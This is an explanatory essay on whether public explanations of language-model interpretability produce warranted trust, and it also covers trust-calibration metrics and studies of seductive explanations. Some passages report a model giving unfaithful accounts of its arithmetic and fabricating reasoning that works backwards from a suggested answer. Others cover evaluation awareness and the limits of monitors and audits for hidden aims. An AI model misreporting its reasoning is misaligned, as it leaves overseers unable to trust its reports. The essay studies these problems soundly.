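# Do Lay Explanations of AI Internals Build Warranted Trust?

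## What does a lay explanation of a model's internals show, and what does it leave out?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Training adjusts billions of numbers until these predictions are good. Developers do not write the rules the model follows, and they do not know how it does most of what it does. Interpretability research studies a model's internals, the numbers and computations inside it, to find out what the model represents and how it computes. Developers now publish the results for the general public as well as for specialists, in blog posts, diagrams, dashboards and interactive demonstrations. It is still unclear whether such explanations help people trust a model when it deserves trust, or reassure them whether or not it does.

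Suppose a user, an auditor and a legislator see the same picture. It shows the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and marks the word "rabbit" as present inside the model before the model has written any of the second line. The caption describes this as thinking ahead. The picture resembles one in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a public post about the company's research on its own model, Claude. The user wants to know whether to believe Claude's answers, the auditor must find out whether the model has aims it does not disclose, and the legislator wonders whether companies can look inside their models on demand. How much the picture helps any of them depends on what the researchers measured to draw it.

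### Activations, directions and interventions

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool for people with no background in machine learning and gives a plain account of how a language model works. A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words (one version of Meta's Llama splits "Colosseum" into four). It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the list, partly by drawing on the lists at earlier positions in the text, a step known as attention. The list at one layer and one position is called an activation. After the last layer, a final step converts the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses those scores to choose the next token. It then adds that token to its input and runs again. Any "thought" described in a lay explanation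 is some pattern in these lists.

A single number in a list seldom means anything alone, because models represent more concepts than they have numbers to hold them. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions instead: consistent ways in which the whole list shifts when the concept is in play. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, show how to find one. For empathy, they had one model write five pairs of instructions, one of each pair asking for compassion and the other for detachment, and combined these with 40 situations, such as a friend losing a job. A small Llama model wrote the resulting 400 responses. Another model rated each response for empathy, and the researchers kept only those that had followed their instructions. They then averaged the activations in each group and subtracted:

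v = mean(a_warm) − mean(a_cold)

To score a new chatbot, the researchers take the activation *a* at the last token of its instructions and measure how far it extends along the direction *v*, using the projection (a · v) / |v|. A high score predicts, before the chatbot has written anything, that it will come across as empathetic. The researchers chose the name "empathy," though, and if the warm responses also tended to be longer or more informal, the direction will reflect those traits too.

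Researchers can also translate activations into words with the logit lens, which applies the model's final step early, at an intermediate layer. That step turns a list of numbers into scores for tokens. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, "France" scores highest for the layer-20 activation at the word "Tower" in a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, and "Paris" ranks third. The reading is approximate because a token that leads at one layer may rank lower at a later one, and information the model relies on may never reach the top of the ranking.

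Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe an activation in whole sentences and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the higher the description scores. The trained systems recover 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations. But the training does not directly reward true descriptions, and the descriptions make false statements about the input at a substantial rate. They are more reliable about themes than details. For a passage on Korean historical records, the system correctly gave the subject but named a source that the passage never mentions.

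Everything so far concerns what an activation contains, but the model may not use that information. To test whether it does, researchers change the activation and see whether the output changes. In activation patching, they run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which gives "Paris", and on "The Colosseum is in", which gives "Rome". Then they run the Colosseum prompt again with one activation replaced by the corresponding one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output changes to "Paris", that activation carried enough information to change the answer. If it stays "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else.

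Tests of this sort have produced causal evidence for the rabbit picture. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted the "rabbit" pattern, Claude ended its line with "habit" instead. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind the post, also reports inserting a chosen end-word in a random sample of 25 poems. The line ended on that word in 70 percent of cases. This evidence covers one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku from 2024, doing one kind of task.

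### Four lay formats

A readout is any display, score or sentence that reports what a method found in a model's internals. Outsiders rarely see a readout in its raw form, and instead get a metaphor, a picture, a plain-language summary or a tool they can operate, often in combination.

Metaphors dominate the introductions. Anthropic describes using a "microscope" to do "AI biology", and its paper *A global workspace in language models* (2026) opens by describing how the reader's brain adjusts their posture. Metaphors spare readers the mathematics but carry their own assumptions. Someone who hears "microscope" will suppose that the instrument shows the model itself. Researchers are more guarded when writing for each other. Lindsey and colleagues caution in a note that their comparison between the units they find and biological cells "shouldn't be taken too literally", since a cell is well defined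 and their units are not. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, likewise distinguishes the space that the company's instrument reads from the model's "cognitive space", which researchers hope the first space approximates.

A picture or dashboard compresses many numbers into a shape. Karny and colleagues draw their trait scores as a sunburst, a ring of segments that extend further out as the score rises, so a user can see a lopsided personality as a jagged outline before reading any values. But each segment's length is a projection onto a direction, and a user could easily mistake it for a measured rate of behavior.

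In a plain-language summary, most of the simplifying happens in the verb. "Claude plans ahead" roughly means that patterns associated with possible rhymes were active at the line break, and changing them changed the ending. The short version is much easier to remember, but it makes what happened on one prompt sound like a general trait of Claude.

Hands-on tools let readers choose the prompt. In PatchLens, a user drags one activation onto another and watches the prediction change. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a public viewer for the company's own diagrams, which, in its words, "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. Readers who can type any prompt will eventually try one that the method handles badly, which a selected example never shows. However, they also have to design the experiment themselves.

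### Readouts, reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations

Models also produce explanations of their own answers, which are easy to mistake for readouts of their internals. When asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. When asked how it got there, it describes the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation and found two parallel pathways, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. The model's account was a post-hoc explanation, a justification produced after the answer that need not reflect how the answer arose. It has high plausibility (readers find it convincing) but low faithfulness (it does not accurately describe the process behind the output). Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned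 to do sums by a separate route.

A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. It is also output rather than a record of activations, though the model reads it back while writing the rest. Sometimes the trace matches the computation. When the same researchers had Claude work out the square root of 0.64, both the trace and the internal computation used the square root of 64. They also gave Claude a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot readily compute, along with a suggested answer. Claude worked backwards from the suggestion to produce the calculation in the trace, and when the researchers changed the suggestion, the reasoning ended at the new figure.

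Much of the appeal of readouts is that they draw on a model's activations rather than its written reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports a growing worry that newer models do more of their problem-solving without writing it down, so people who monitor the written reasoning will catch less. Lindsey also reports that Anthropic's team is moving away from its old goal of a full mechanistic account and toward tools that help with safety work now. But a readout is not necessarily faithful because it draws on activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found false sentences in readouts that were as fluent as the true ones, and readers cannot identify them from the wording alone.

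### "Tracing the thoughts" beside its technical papers

Anthropic published its post on 27 March 2025 together with two long papers, so comparing the post with the papers can show what the simplification removed. The comparison gives no evidence about how readers of either version came to trust Claude.

In one of the post's examples, Claude has to name the capital of the state where Dallas is located. Anthropic says that Claude first activates features for "Dallas is in Texas" and then connects these to the idea that the capital of Texas is Austin. That sentence describes Claude only indirectly, because the researchers traced a substitute they had trained for part of its machinery. According to *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the substitute is built from up to 30 million units called features, many of which respond to a recognizable concept. It is inexact, with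 a reconstruction error of 21.7 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. On prompts that excluded the easiest predictions, a substitute of the same type for a smaller test model picked the same next token as the original half the time. For each prompt studied, the researchers add a correction that makes the outputs agree exactly, but nobody can interpret the correction.

Next, the researchers draw a graph of which features influence which, and prune it. At the default setting, pruning cut one graph from 236 nodes to 55 and lowered its completeness score (roughly, how much of the influence the visible nodes account for) from 0.87 to 0.70. The researchers then sort the remaining nodes into labeled groups by hand. Lindsey and colleagues call the resulting diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications".

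The graphs leave out attention from the start, and it is never added back. They show what information moved from one position to another, but not why it moved. For some prompts, the reason is what a reader would want to know. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. Their graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that responds to whatever text follows "(b)", but doesn't show how the model picked out 1945. The researchers had to investigate further to find features that seem to mark the correct option.

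Anthropic warns the public about this kind of loss. Before giving examples, its post says that the method "only captures a fraction of the total computation" even on short, simple prompts, that some of what it shows may be an artifact of the tools, and that analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words takes hours of human effort. Someone who read only the post, but read it carefully, would know that the view is partial but not how much it leaves out.

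The same reader would not know how often the method works. Lindsey and colleagues report "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their examples success cases and "undoubtedly a biased sample". The post presents these examples as some of the "most striking" findings, which hints at selection, but also as studies of tasks "representative of ten crucial model behaviors". "Representative" presumably means that each task stands for a type of behavior, but a newcomer could well read it as "typical". The caveat about a fraction of the computation concerns how much the researchers see when the method succeeds, so a reader cannot infer from it that about three in four prompts yielded nothing satisfying.

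The individual examples lost qualifications as well:

| Example | Anthropic's public post | Lindsey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rhyming couplet | Claude plans its rhymes ahead | Features for planned words appeared in about half of the poems examined |
| Capital of Dallas's state | Claude combines two facts rather than reciting a memorized answer | The two-step route exists alongside a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin |
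| "Opposite of small" in three languages | Evidence of a shared conceptual space | Shared features, with English as the default output |
| Cosine of a large number | No evidence that the claimed calculation took place | No evidence either, but the method could have missed a computation |
| Coded request for bomb instructions | Pressure to finish a grammatical sentence delays the refusal | The key step toward refusal seems to run through attention, which the graphs do not show |

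Nothing in the right-hand column contradicts the middle one, but every omission makes either the model or the instrument look tidier than the researchers found it.

For an auditor, the most important gap concerns safety. Anthropic writes in the post that transparency into a model's mechanisms lets the company check "whether it's worthy of our trust", and that the methods might help to expose concerning thought processes "with future refinement". Lindsey and colleagues, however, see a "very significant likelihood" that the present method would miss the computation that mattered, and they conclude that finding no problems should only modestly lower anyone's estimate that a model is dangerous. The post gives an auditor a good reason to try the tool but doesn't explain how little a clean result would mean.

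A more recent pair of documents shows that a public explanation can include the main caveat and still omit another. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the lay companion to the sentence-writing method, says the most important limitation is that the explanations can be wrong, and gives an invented phrase as an example. It also reports that the method indicates Claude is aware of being evaluated on 26 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues calculate such figures by sampling 50 points in a response and counting the whole response if the description at any one of them refers to a test. They call this rule arbitrary and warn that the percentages are suitable for comparing one condition with another but do not estimate how often the model believes it is being tested. The public post gives the percentage without this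 warning.

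## When is trust warranted, and how can an experiment tell?

A person who reads a post like Anthropic's may trust Claude more afterward. Whether that is good depends on why their trust rose. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines warranted trust as trust that results from trustworthiness. The reader's trust is warranted if it would change as a result of the model becoming more or less trustworthy. Otherwise it is unwarranted, even if the model is excellent.

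### Trust that would change with the model

Jacovi and colleagues illustrate this with a polished interface. Companies with large budgets tend to produce both good models and attractive interfaces, so a user who judges by the interface will often end up with a good model. But the company could put a much worse model behind the same interface, and the user would feel just as confident. Trust like this can be at the right level by luck. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) therefore distinguishes warranted trust from appropriate trust, and allows that some appropriate trust is not warranted.

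The definition applies separately to each thing a person trusts a model to do, such as answering correctly or treating people of different races equally. Jacovi and colleagues call each of these a "contract". Evidence about one contract may not help in judging another. The "rabbit" picture supports a claim about how Claude writes couplets, but not a claim that its medical advice is sound. Trust also requires the person to have something to lose, so in Jacovi and colleagues' view, asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

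They propose a test with three steps. Researchers measure trust, change how trustworthy the model really is (by damaging it, say), and measure trust again. The more the trust moves, the more of it was warranted. To apply this to an explanation, researchers also need people who never see the explanation, because anyone who watches a damaged model fail will trust it less. With four groups, they can calculate:

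gain = (T_good,shown − T_bad,shown) − (T_good,hidden − T_bad,hidden)

Here T is a group's average trust, "good" and "bad" are the intact and damaged models, and "shown" and "hidden" mark whether the group saw the explanation. A positive gain means the explanation helped people's trust match whether the model was intact or damaged. If the explanation raises trust in both models by the same amount, the gain is zero.

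### Appropriate reliance

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed research on autopilots, plant controllers and similar systems. They distinguished trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behavior. People can rely on automation too much. The cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours. People can also rely on automation too little, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers. Later researchers used "appropriate reliance" to mean using a system's output when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong.

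Lee and See describe several ways trust can fit a system well or badly. Calibration is the match between a user's trust and the system's capability. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes, so a user whose trust barely changes as a chatbot's accuracy rises from 50 to 99 percent has poor resolution. Specificity is whether the user trusts particular functions at particular moments or the system as a whole. Their advice to designers was "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

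They also distinguish what a system does (performance), how it works (process) and why someone built it (purpose). People use information about one to infer the others. A lay explanation of internals mostly describes process, but readers usually want to know about performance or purpose. They have to infer these themselves, and may do so poorly.

A higher trust rating alone doesn't show whether an explanation helped. If an explanation raises the average rating from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale, the increase is good if a 6 is warranted but harmful if a 3 is. We can't tell which from the scale, because nobody has defined what level of reliability a 5 represents.

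Ratings also predict behavior only weakly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much participants said they would rely on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations, so stated reliance accounted for only 18 percent of the variation in how often they did so. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and concluded that feelings of trust do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

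### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Calibration error is the distance between a person's judgment and the system's performance, with both on the same scale:

calibration error = |t − p|

If a user expects 90 percent of a chatbot's answers to be correct and 70 percent are, the error is 20 points. Without the absolute value, a positive difference means overtrust and a negative one means distrust. When people give a confidence figure for every answer, researchers can group the answers by confidence and average the gaps:

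calibration error = Σ (n_k / N) × |confidence_k − accuracy_k|

Here n_k is the number of answers in group k, and N is the total. (Studies in which people view a model's activations use a root-mean-square score instead.)

The choice of p can change whether trust counts as warranted. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) asked 418 British adults to judge an AI system that screens images of skin lesions for melanoma. The study compared their trust with the system's overall accuracy, its accuracy on the 15 cases each person saw, and other benchmarks such as recall, the share of melanomas the system caught. The same rating could be too high by one benchmark and too low by another. It was also unclear what the ratings measured, because participants' scores for trust, trustworthiness and estimated accuracy correlated at 0.87 to 0.93. Participants seem to have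 treated the three questions almost as one.

Good calibration does not guarantee that a person can spot errors. Someone who assigns 80 percent confidence to every answer from a system that is right 80 percent of the time has a calibration error of zero, but no idea which answers are wrong. To measure discrimination, researchers need two acceptance rates:

H = correct outputs accepted / all correct outputs

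F = incorrect outputs accepted / all incorrect outputs

F measures overreliance, and the "false trust" that Palod and colleagues report is a measure of this sort. An explanation that makes people more agreeable will raise both rates. One that helps them tell right from wrong will widen the gap between them. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, separate these effects with signal detection theory, a method for studying how people pick out signals from noise:

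d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. A d′ ("d-prime") of zero means the person accepts correct and incorrect outputs at the same rate. The second number, c, measures the person's overall tendency to accept or reject outputs, and is negative for people who tend to accept and positive for people who tend to reject. Because z is infinite at 0 and 100 percent, researchers often add 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of cases, as in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026).

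### Two explanations that raise trust equally

In a hypothetical experiment, a chatbot answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly. One group of users sees only the answers. A second group also sees an attractive diagram of the model's "reasoning circuit", which looks much the same whether the answer is right or wrong. A third group sees the answers with a "recall gauge", which usually reads low when the model is guessing.

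| | Answers only | Circuit diagram | Recall gauge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating (1 to 7) | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Answers accepted, out of 100 | 56 | 71 | 71 |
| Correct answers accepted, out of 80 | 48 (60%) | 60 (75%) | 68 (85%) |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 8 (40%) | 11 (55%) | 3 (15%) |
| Discrimination, d′ | 0.51 | 0.55 | 2.07 |
| Leaning, c | 0 | −0.40 | 0 |

The diagram and the gauge have the same effect on trust and on the total number of answers people accept. But the diagram mostly makes people accept answers more often, while the gauge helps them find the mistakes. A study that measured only trust and total acceptance would not detect this difference.

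Counting good decisions doesn't entirely solve the problem. If accepting a correct answer and rejecting a wrong one both count as good, users make 60 good decisions with no explanation, 69 with the diagram and 85 with the gauge. The diagram raises the count only because this chatbot is usually right. Suppose the company replaces it with one that answers 20 of the 100 questions correctly, and users accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. The diagram group now makes 51 good decisions, fewer than the 60 made with no explanation, while the gauge group still makes 85. Decision accuracy was nonetheless the most common measure in Raees and Papangelis's review, appearing in 16 of the 22 studies.

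*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found something like the diagram's effect in real data. Written explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often participants followed the AI did not measurably differ between correct and incorrect advice, and the researchers warn against interpreting the gain as a better ability to tell the two apart.

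### Why the person's first answer matters

Acceptance rates have a further weakness. If a person already believes that a hotel review is fake and the AI agrees, the person's acceptance tells researchers nothing about whether they weighed the advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have participants answer first, then see the advice, and then answer again. They count only the cases in which the person and the AI disagree and one of them is right:

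RAIR = switches to correct advice / cases where the person began wrong and the advice was correct

RSR = refusals of incorrect advice / cases where the person began right and the advice was incorrect

RAIR stands for relative AI reliance and RSR for relative self-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues call the pair "appropriateness of reliance", and a perfect user would score 1 on both. A general shift toward accepting advice raises RAIR and lowers RSR. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports this trade-off for explanations that included similar examples. They produced a higher RAIR than explanations that pointed to features of the case, but a lower RSR than no explanation.

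Researchers have not settled on this measure. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used it and ten used an older approach that ignores the person's first answer. The older approach counts a case as appropriate reliance even when the person was already right and the AI only agreed.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measure with 200 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They chose the reviews so that the AI's advice was wrong half the time. Half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI, a simple text classifier. With highlights, RAIR rose from 29.6 to 38.9 percent (p = 0.05). RSR fell from 71.9 to 69.5 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Trust ratings barely changed (4.45 without highlights, 4.4 with them), so a trust questionnaire alone would not have detected the change in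 behavior.

Without highlights, participants mostly kept their first answer whether the AI was right or wrong. They switched to its answer 29.6 percent of the time when it was right and 28.1 percent when it was wrong, so the high RSR may not show, as the researchers conclude, that people were good at recognizing wrong advice. If RAIR is treated as H and 1 − RSR as F, d′ is roughly 0.04 without highlights and 0.23 with them. This rough calculation from group averages suggests that people could barely tell right advice from wrong without highlights and only slightly better with them.

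Berger and colleagues found a similar reluctance in a larger sample, pooling ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its advice in 34 percent of the cases where it was correct and 20 percent of the cases where it was wrong. Those rates imply a d′ of about 0.43, meaning people were not very good at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, and a c of about 0.63, meaning they were reluctant to take advice of either kind. Four of the datasets included explanations, in 16 versions, which did not consistently improve discrimination.

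This evidence bears only indirectly on readouts, because participants saw highlighted words, image heat maps, similar examples or short written reasons, and none saw a language model's activations. The measures are fairly easy to apply to users who ask a chatbot questions with checkable answers, but much harder to apply to the auditor and the legislator.

### A clean readout is a single judgment

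A safety claim often concerns behavior that is rare or that the model conceals. An auditor who must decide whether a model has a hidden aim makes one judgment about one model, with no known answer to check it against, so we cannot calculate H or F. Jacovi and colleagues make the related point that tests in which people predict a model's output case by case cannot cover properties like privacy, which do not show up in any single case.

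Experience with a model doesn't help people much either in judging whether to trust it. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000, a person who has 100 conversations with it has a 99 percent chance of never seeing this happen. Their trust will reasonably grow, even though 100 safe conversations are almost no evidence against a danger this rare.

An interpretability tool might improve on this, but only by an amount that depends on how often it errs. Suppose that 10 percent of models like this one have a hidden fault. The tool detects 60 percent of faults and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of sound models. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are faulty, and the tool misses 40 of them. The other 900 are sound, and the tool correctly clears 855. So 895 models get a clean readout, and 40 of those have the fault:

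P(fault | clean) = (0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.04 / 0.895 ≈ 4.5%

A clean readout should therefore lower a person's estimate of the risk from 10 percent to about 4.5 percent. Someone who takes it as proof of safety and drops to zero is falsely reassured, while someone who stays at 10 percent is underconfident because they have ignored real evidence. Trust should rise here, so an experiment should test whether it rises by the right amount.

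A seven-point trust scale is too coarse to show whether trust rose by the right amount. The readout justifies raising confidence that the model is sound from 90 to 95.5 percent, but a participant who feels 95.5 percent sure may tick the same box as one who feels certain. Researchers would do better to ask people for the probability of a fault before and after they see the readout, and to compare the second answer with the calculated probability.

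The calculated figure depends heavily on the detection rate. If the tool finds only 10 percent of faults, a clean readout leaves the risk at 9.5 percent, and someone who ignored the readout would be nearly right about the risk. If it finds 95 percent, the risk falls to 0.6 percent. The screen would be green in both cases. Lindsey and colleagues' caution about clean results is, in effect, a warning that their method may have a low detection rate.

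The form of the message may also matter. Lee and See distinguish systems that signal normal operation from those that raise an alarm, and cite experiments by Meyer in which people were more cautious with alarms. Meyer's participants were not auditing language models, but the result gives some reason to worry that auditors will be less cautious with a dashboard that shows no problems than with one that raises an alarm.

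Researchers can get a run of scored cases again by planting faults in some of a set of models and asking people to judge each model from its readout. H, F and d′ then apply again, and the detection rate is known. But Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust in a test is only as good as the match between the test cases and the cases people will face. If real hidden aims are harder to detect than planted ones, the measured detection rate will be too high, and even a participant who did the arithmetic perfectly would be falsely reassured about a real model.

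## Why do explanations satisfy people who cannot check them?

Few people who read about a model's internals can check what they read. They don't have the activations, and most would not know how to interpret them, so they have to rely on other cues, such as whether the explanation sounds scientific or is easy to follow. Psychologists have studied these cues for years, mostly with explanations of human behavior, chemistry and biology, and only occasionally of AI. Most of their experiments measure how satisfying people find an explanation. Satisfaction is different from trust, and even more different from reliance, so the results can suggest why a poor account of a model might please its readers, but not how many of them would use the model unwisely.

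### Irrelevant brain science

In *The seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) wrote good and bad explanations for 18 findings, each with and without irrelevant brain science. One finding was the curse of knowledge, the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view and project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. To both, they added that brain scans linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, which tells readers where it happens but not why.

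*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff et al., 2024) summarizes the original study, in which 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students rated bad explanations higher when the explanations mentioned the brain. The 48 experts did not, and they found good explanations less satisfying when the brain was mentioned.

The explanations with brain science were also longer, and people tend to prefer long explanations. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) therefore wrote long and short versions of each. On a scale from −3 to 3, explanations with brain science averaged 0.34 and those without it 0.11. Long explanations averaged 0.34 and short ones 0.12. The two effects were independent, so length does not account for the appeal of brain science.

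In a second experiment, people saw a good and a bad explanation side by side and chose the more satisfying one, or called them equal. They picked the good one in 63.5 percent of trials when neither explanation mentioned the brain, 72 percent when both did, and 51.7 percent when only the bad one did. Brain science thus made people worse at choosing when it appeared only in the bad explanation, though undergraduates accounted for most of the drop. Among online workers, these pairs were not measurably harder than pairs with no brain science.

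A third experiment compared plain phrases such as "brain scans" with technical ones such as "fMRI scans" and "parietal lobe" and found no difference in ratings. If the same is true of AI, a company could remove every technical term from a post about its model and still benefit from mentioning the model's internals.

Irrelevant detail may make explanations more appealing in other sciences as well as neuroscience. In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor added such detail from the next more basic science to explanations. For example, they took a bad explanation of why male anole lizards bob their heads when other males are nearby and added a sentence linking aggression to testosterone. Across 24 findings from six sciences, 259 people rated explanations with such detail 1.26 on average, against 1.04 for explanations of the same length without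 it. When each science was analysed separately, the effect was statistically clear only in psychology. The difference was in the same direction in physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience, and in the opposite direction in social science. People also seem to expect explanations to draw on a more basic science. In *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor, 2018), 82 people asked which research methods would help to answer a scientific question mostly chose methods from the same field or the next more basic one.

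Explanations of AI internals also account for something a model does, such as rhyming or refusing, by describing smaller parts inside it. It is reasonable to expect them to have some of the same appeal, but this is an inference, since the participants read about lizards, not neural networks. The effect was also small in Hopkins and colleagues' experiment, where irrelevant detail added 0.22 points, while good explanations scored 1.23 points higher than bad ones.

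The evidence that brain pictures persuade people is weaker than the evidence that text about brains does. An early study reported that people agreed more with a news article when a brain image appeared beside it, by 0.26 points on a four-point scale. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated the study ten times with 1,971 people. Pooled with the original data, the effect shrank to 0.07 points, with a confidence interval that reached zero. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) also found that brain scan pictures added nothing to the effect of the text. For text, Michael and colleagues repeated the 2008 experiment five times with bad explanations, and the pooled effect was 0.40 points on a seven-point scale.

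The picture and text experiments measured different outcomes, however. Readers of the news article said whether they agreed that brain imaging could work as a lie detector, while readers of the explanations said how satisfied they were. This difference seems to matter, because a meta-analysis of 60 experiments, cited by Väth and colleagues, found a mild effect of brain science overall, but the effect varied by outcome. In an unplanned comparison, it was 0.28 standard deviations on satisfaction and felt understanding but only 0.09 on whether people found the material convincing. An explanation may satisfy readers more without making them believe its conclusion more, so a study of AI explanations that measures only satisfaction could exaggerate the danger.

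Väth and colleagues' results weaken the original claim further. Between 2008 and 2022, they had 887 biology and biochemistry students each rate one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2. The bad explanation averaged −0.04 without brain science and 0.07 with it, while the good one averaged 0.83 without it and 0.28 with it. In an online study of 430 people using all 18 findings, brain science raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise (p < 0.001 for the interaction). Unlike in the original 2008 study, it did not help bad explanations measurably more than good ones.

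The online study may have been too small to detect that pattern, because it recruited fewer than the 1,000 people the researchers had hoped for. Ratings also varied about as much from one finding to another as between good and bad explanations, so an experiment with only a few findings could easily give a different result. Väth and colleagues consider their results broadly in line with the earlier work. The results support the claim that non-experts prefer explanations that include brain science more strongly than they support the claim that brain science raises ratings of bad explanations in particular.

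### Jargon that seems to fill a gap

*How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 people on when and why technical terms make an explanation more satisfying. One question to be explained was why food waste in landfills increases greenhouse gas emissions. A circular explanation was that the waste undergoes chemical transformations that produce greenhouse gases, which a reader could have guessed from the question. A second version added the technical terms "hydrolysis and acidogenesis" for these transformations. The complete explanation described the steps: the waste breaks down into simpler molecules, microorganisms turn these into acids, and bacteria turn the acids into methane where there is no oxygen.

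The first three experiments covered circular explanations, complete ones, and "minimal" ones that gave part of a mechanism. The researchers either added jargon to the plain text or replaced plain words with it. Participants rated how satisfying and how comprehensible each explanation was, from 1 to 7. The table shows how much jargon raised or lowered the ratings compared with the plain version.

| Explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon replacing plain words | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon replacing plain words |
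|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 (not significant) | −0.48 |
| Minimal | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying. It raised their satisfaction score from 2.81 to about 3.5, which was still below the middle of the scale and well below the 4.40 that other participants gave the complete explanations without jargon.

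Cruz and Lombrozo propose that lay readers notice the gap in a plain circular explanation but assume that jargon fills it. They asked another 1,014 people to rate how many gaps each explanation had. People saw fewer gaps in circular explanations that contained jargon, which partly accounted for why they found those explanations more satisfying. Jargon also made the source seem more expert, but it did this for complete explanations too, without making them more satisfying, so respect for expertise cannot be the whole reason.

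Readers might still have learned something from the technical terms. To rule this out, the researchers replaced real terms with invented ones, such as "dryholysis" for "hydrolysis". Even so, people found circular explanations with the invented words more satisfying and less full of gaps than the plain versions. The result held when 1,012 people read the explanations as social media posts. As with the polished interface that Jacovi and colleagues describe, the content cannot explain the reader's approval.

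The researchers then tried two remedies. In one experiment, people rated an explanation, tried to answer a follow-up question about it, and rated it again. Only the complete explanation contained the information needed to answer the question. In another, people wrote their own explanation before giving the second rating. Both remedies roughly halved the rating gap between circular explanations with jargon and those without. The published regression estimates imply that the gap fell from about 1.0 point to 0.5 after the question and from 1.1 to 0.5 after the writing. Almost half of the change after the question came from higher ratings for the plain circular explanations, and the rest came from lower ratings for those with jargon.

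Writing an explanation also helped people judge their own ability slightly better. Participants predicted, before and after writing, how good another person would think their explanation was, and 421 other people later rated the explanations. Only 22 percent of the explanations written after reading jargon contained any. For those without jargon, predictions made before writing had almost no correlation with the ratings (0.06), and predictions made afterward had a weak one (0.16). Cruz and Lombrozo had expected jargon to make people overrate their own explanations, but participants underrated them in every condition.

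These findings seem to conflict with the 2015 experiment in which technical brain terms did no better than plain ones. Perhaps the words "brain scans" already suggested a mechanism, so the technical terms added nothing, whereas in Cruz and Lombrozo's circular explanations only the jargon looked like a mechanism.

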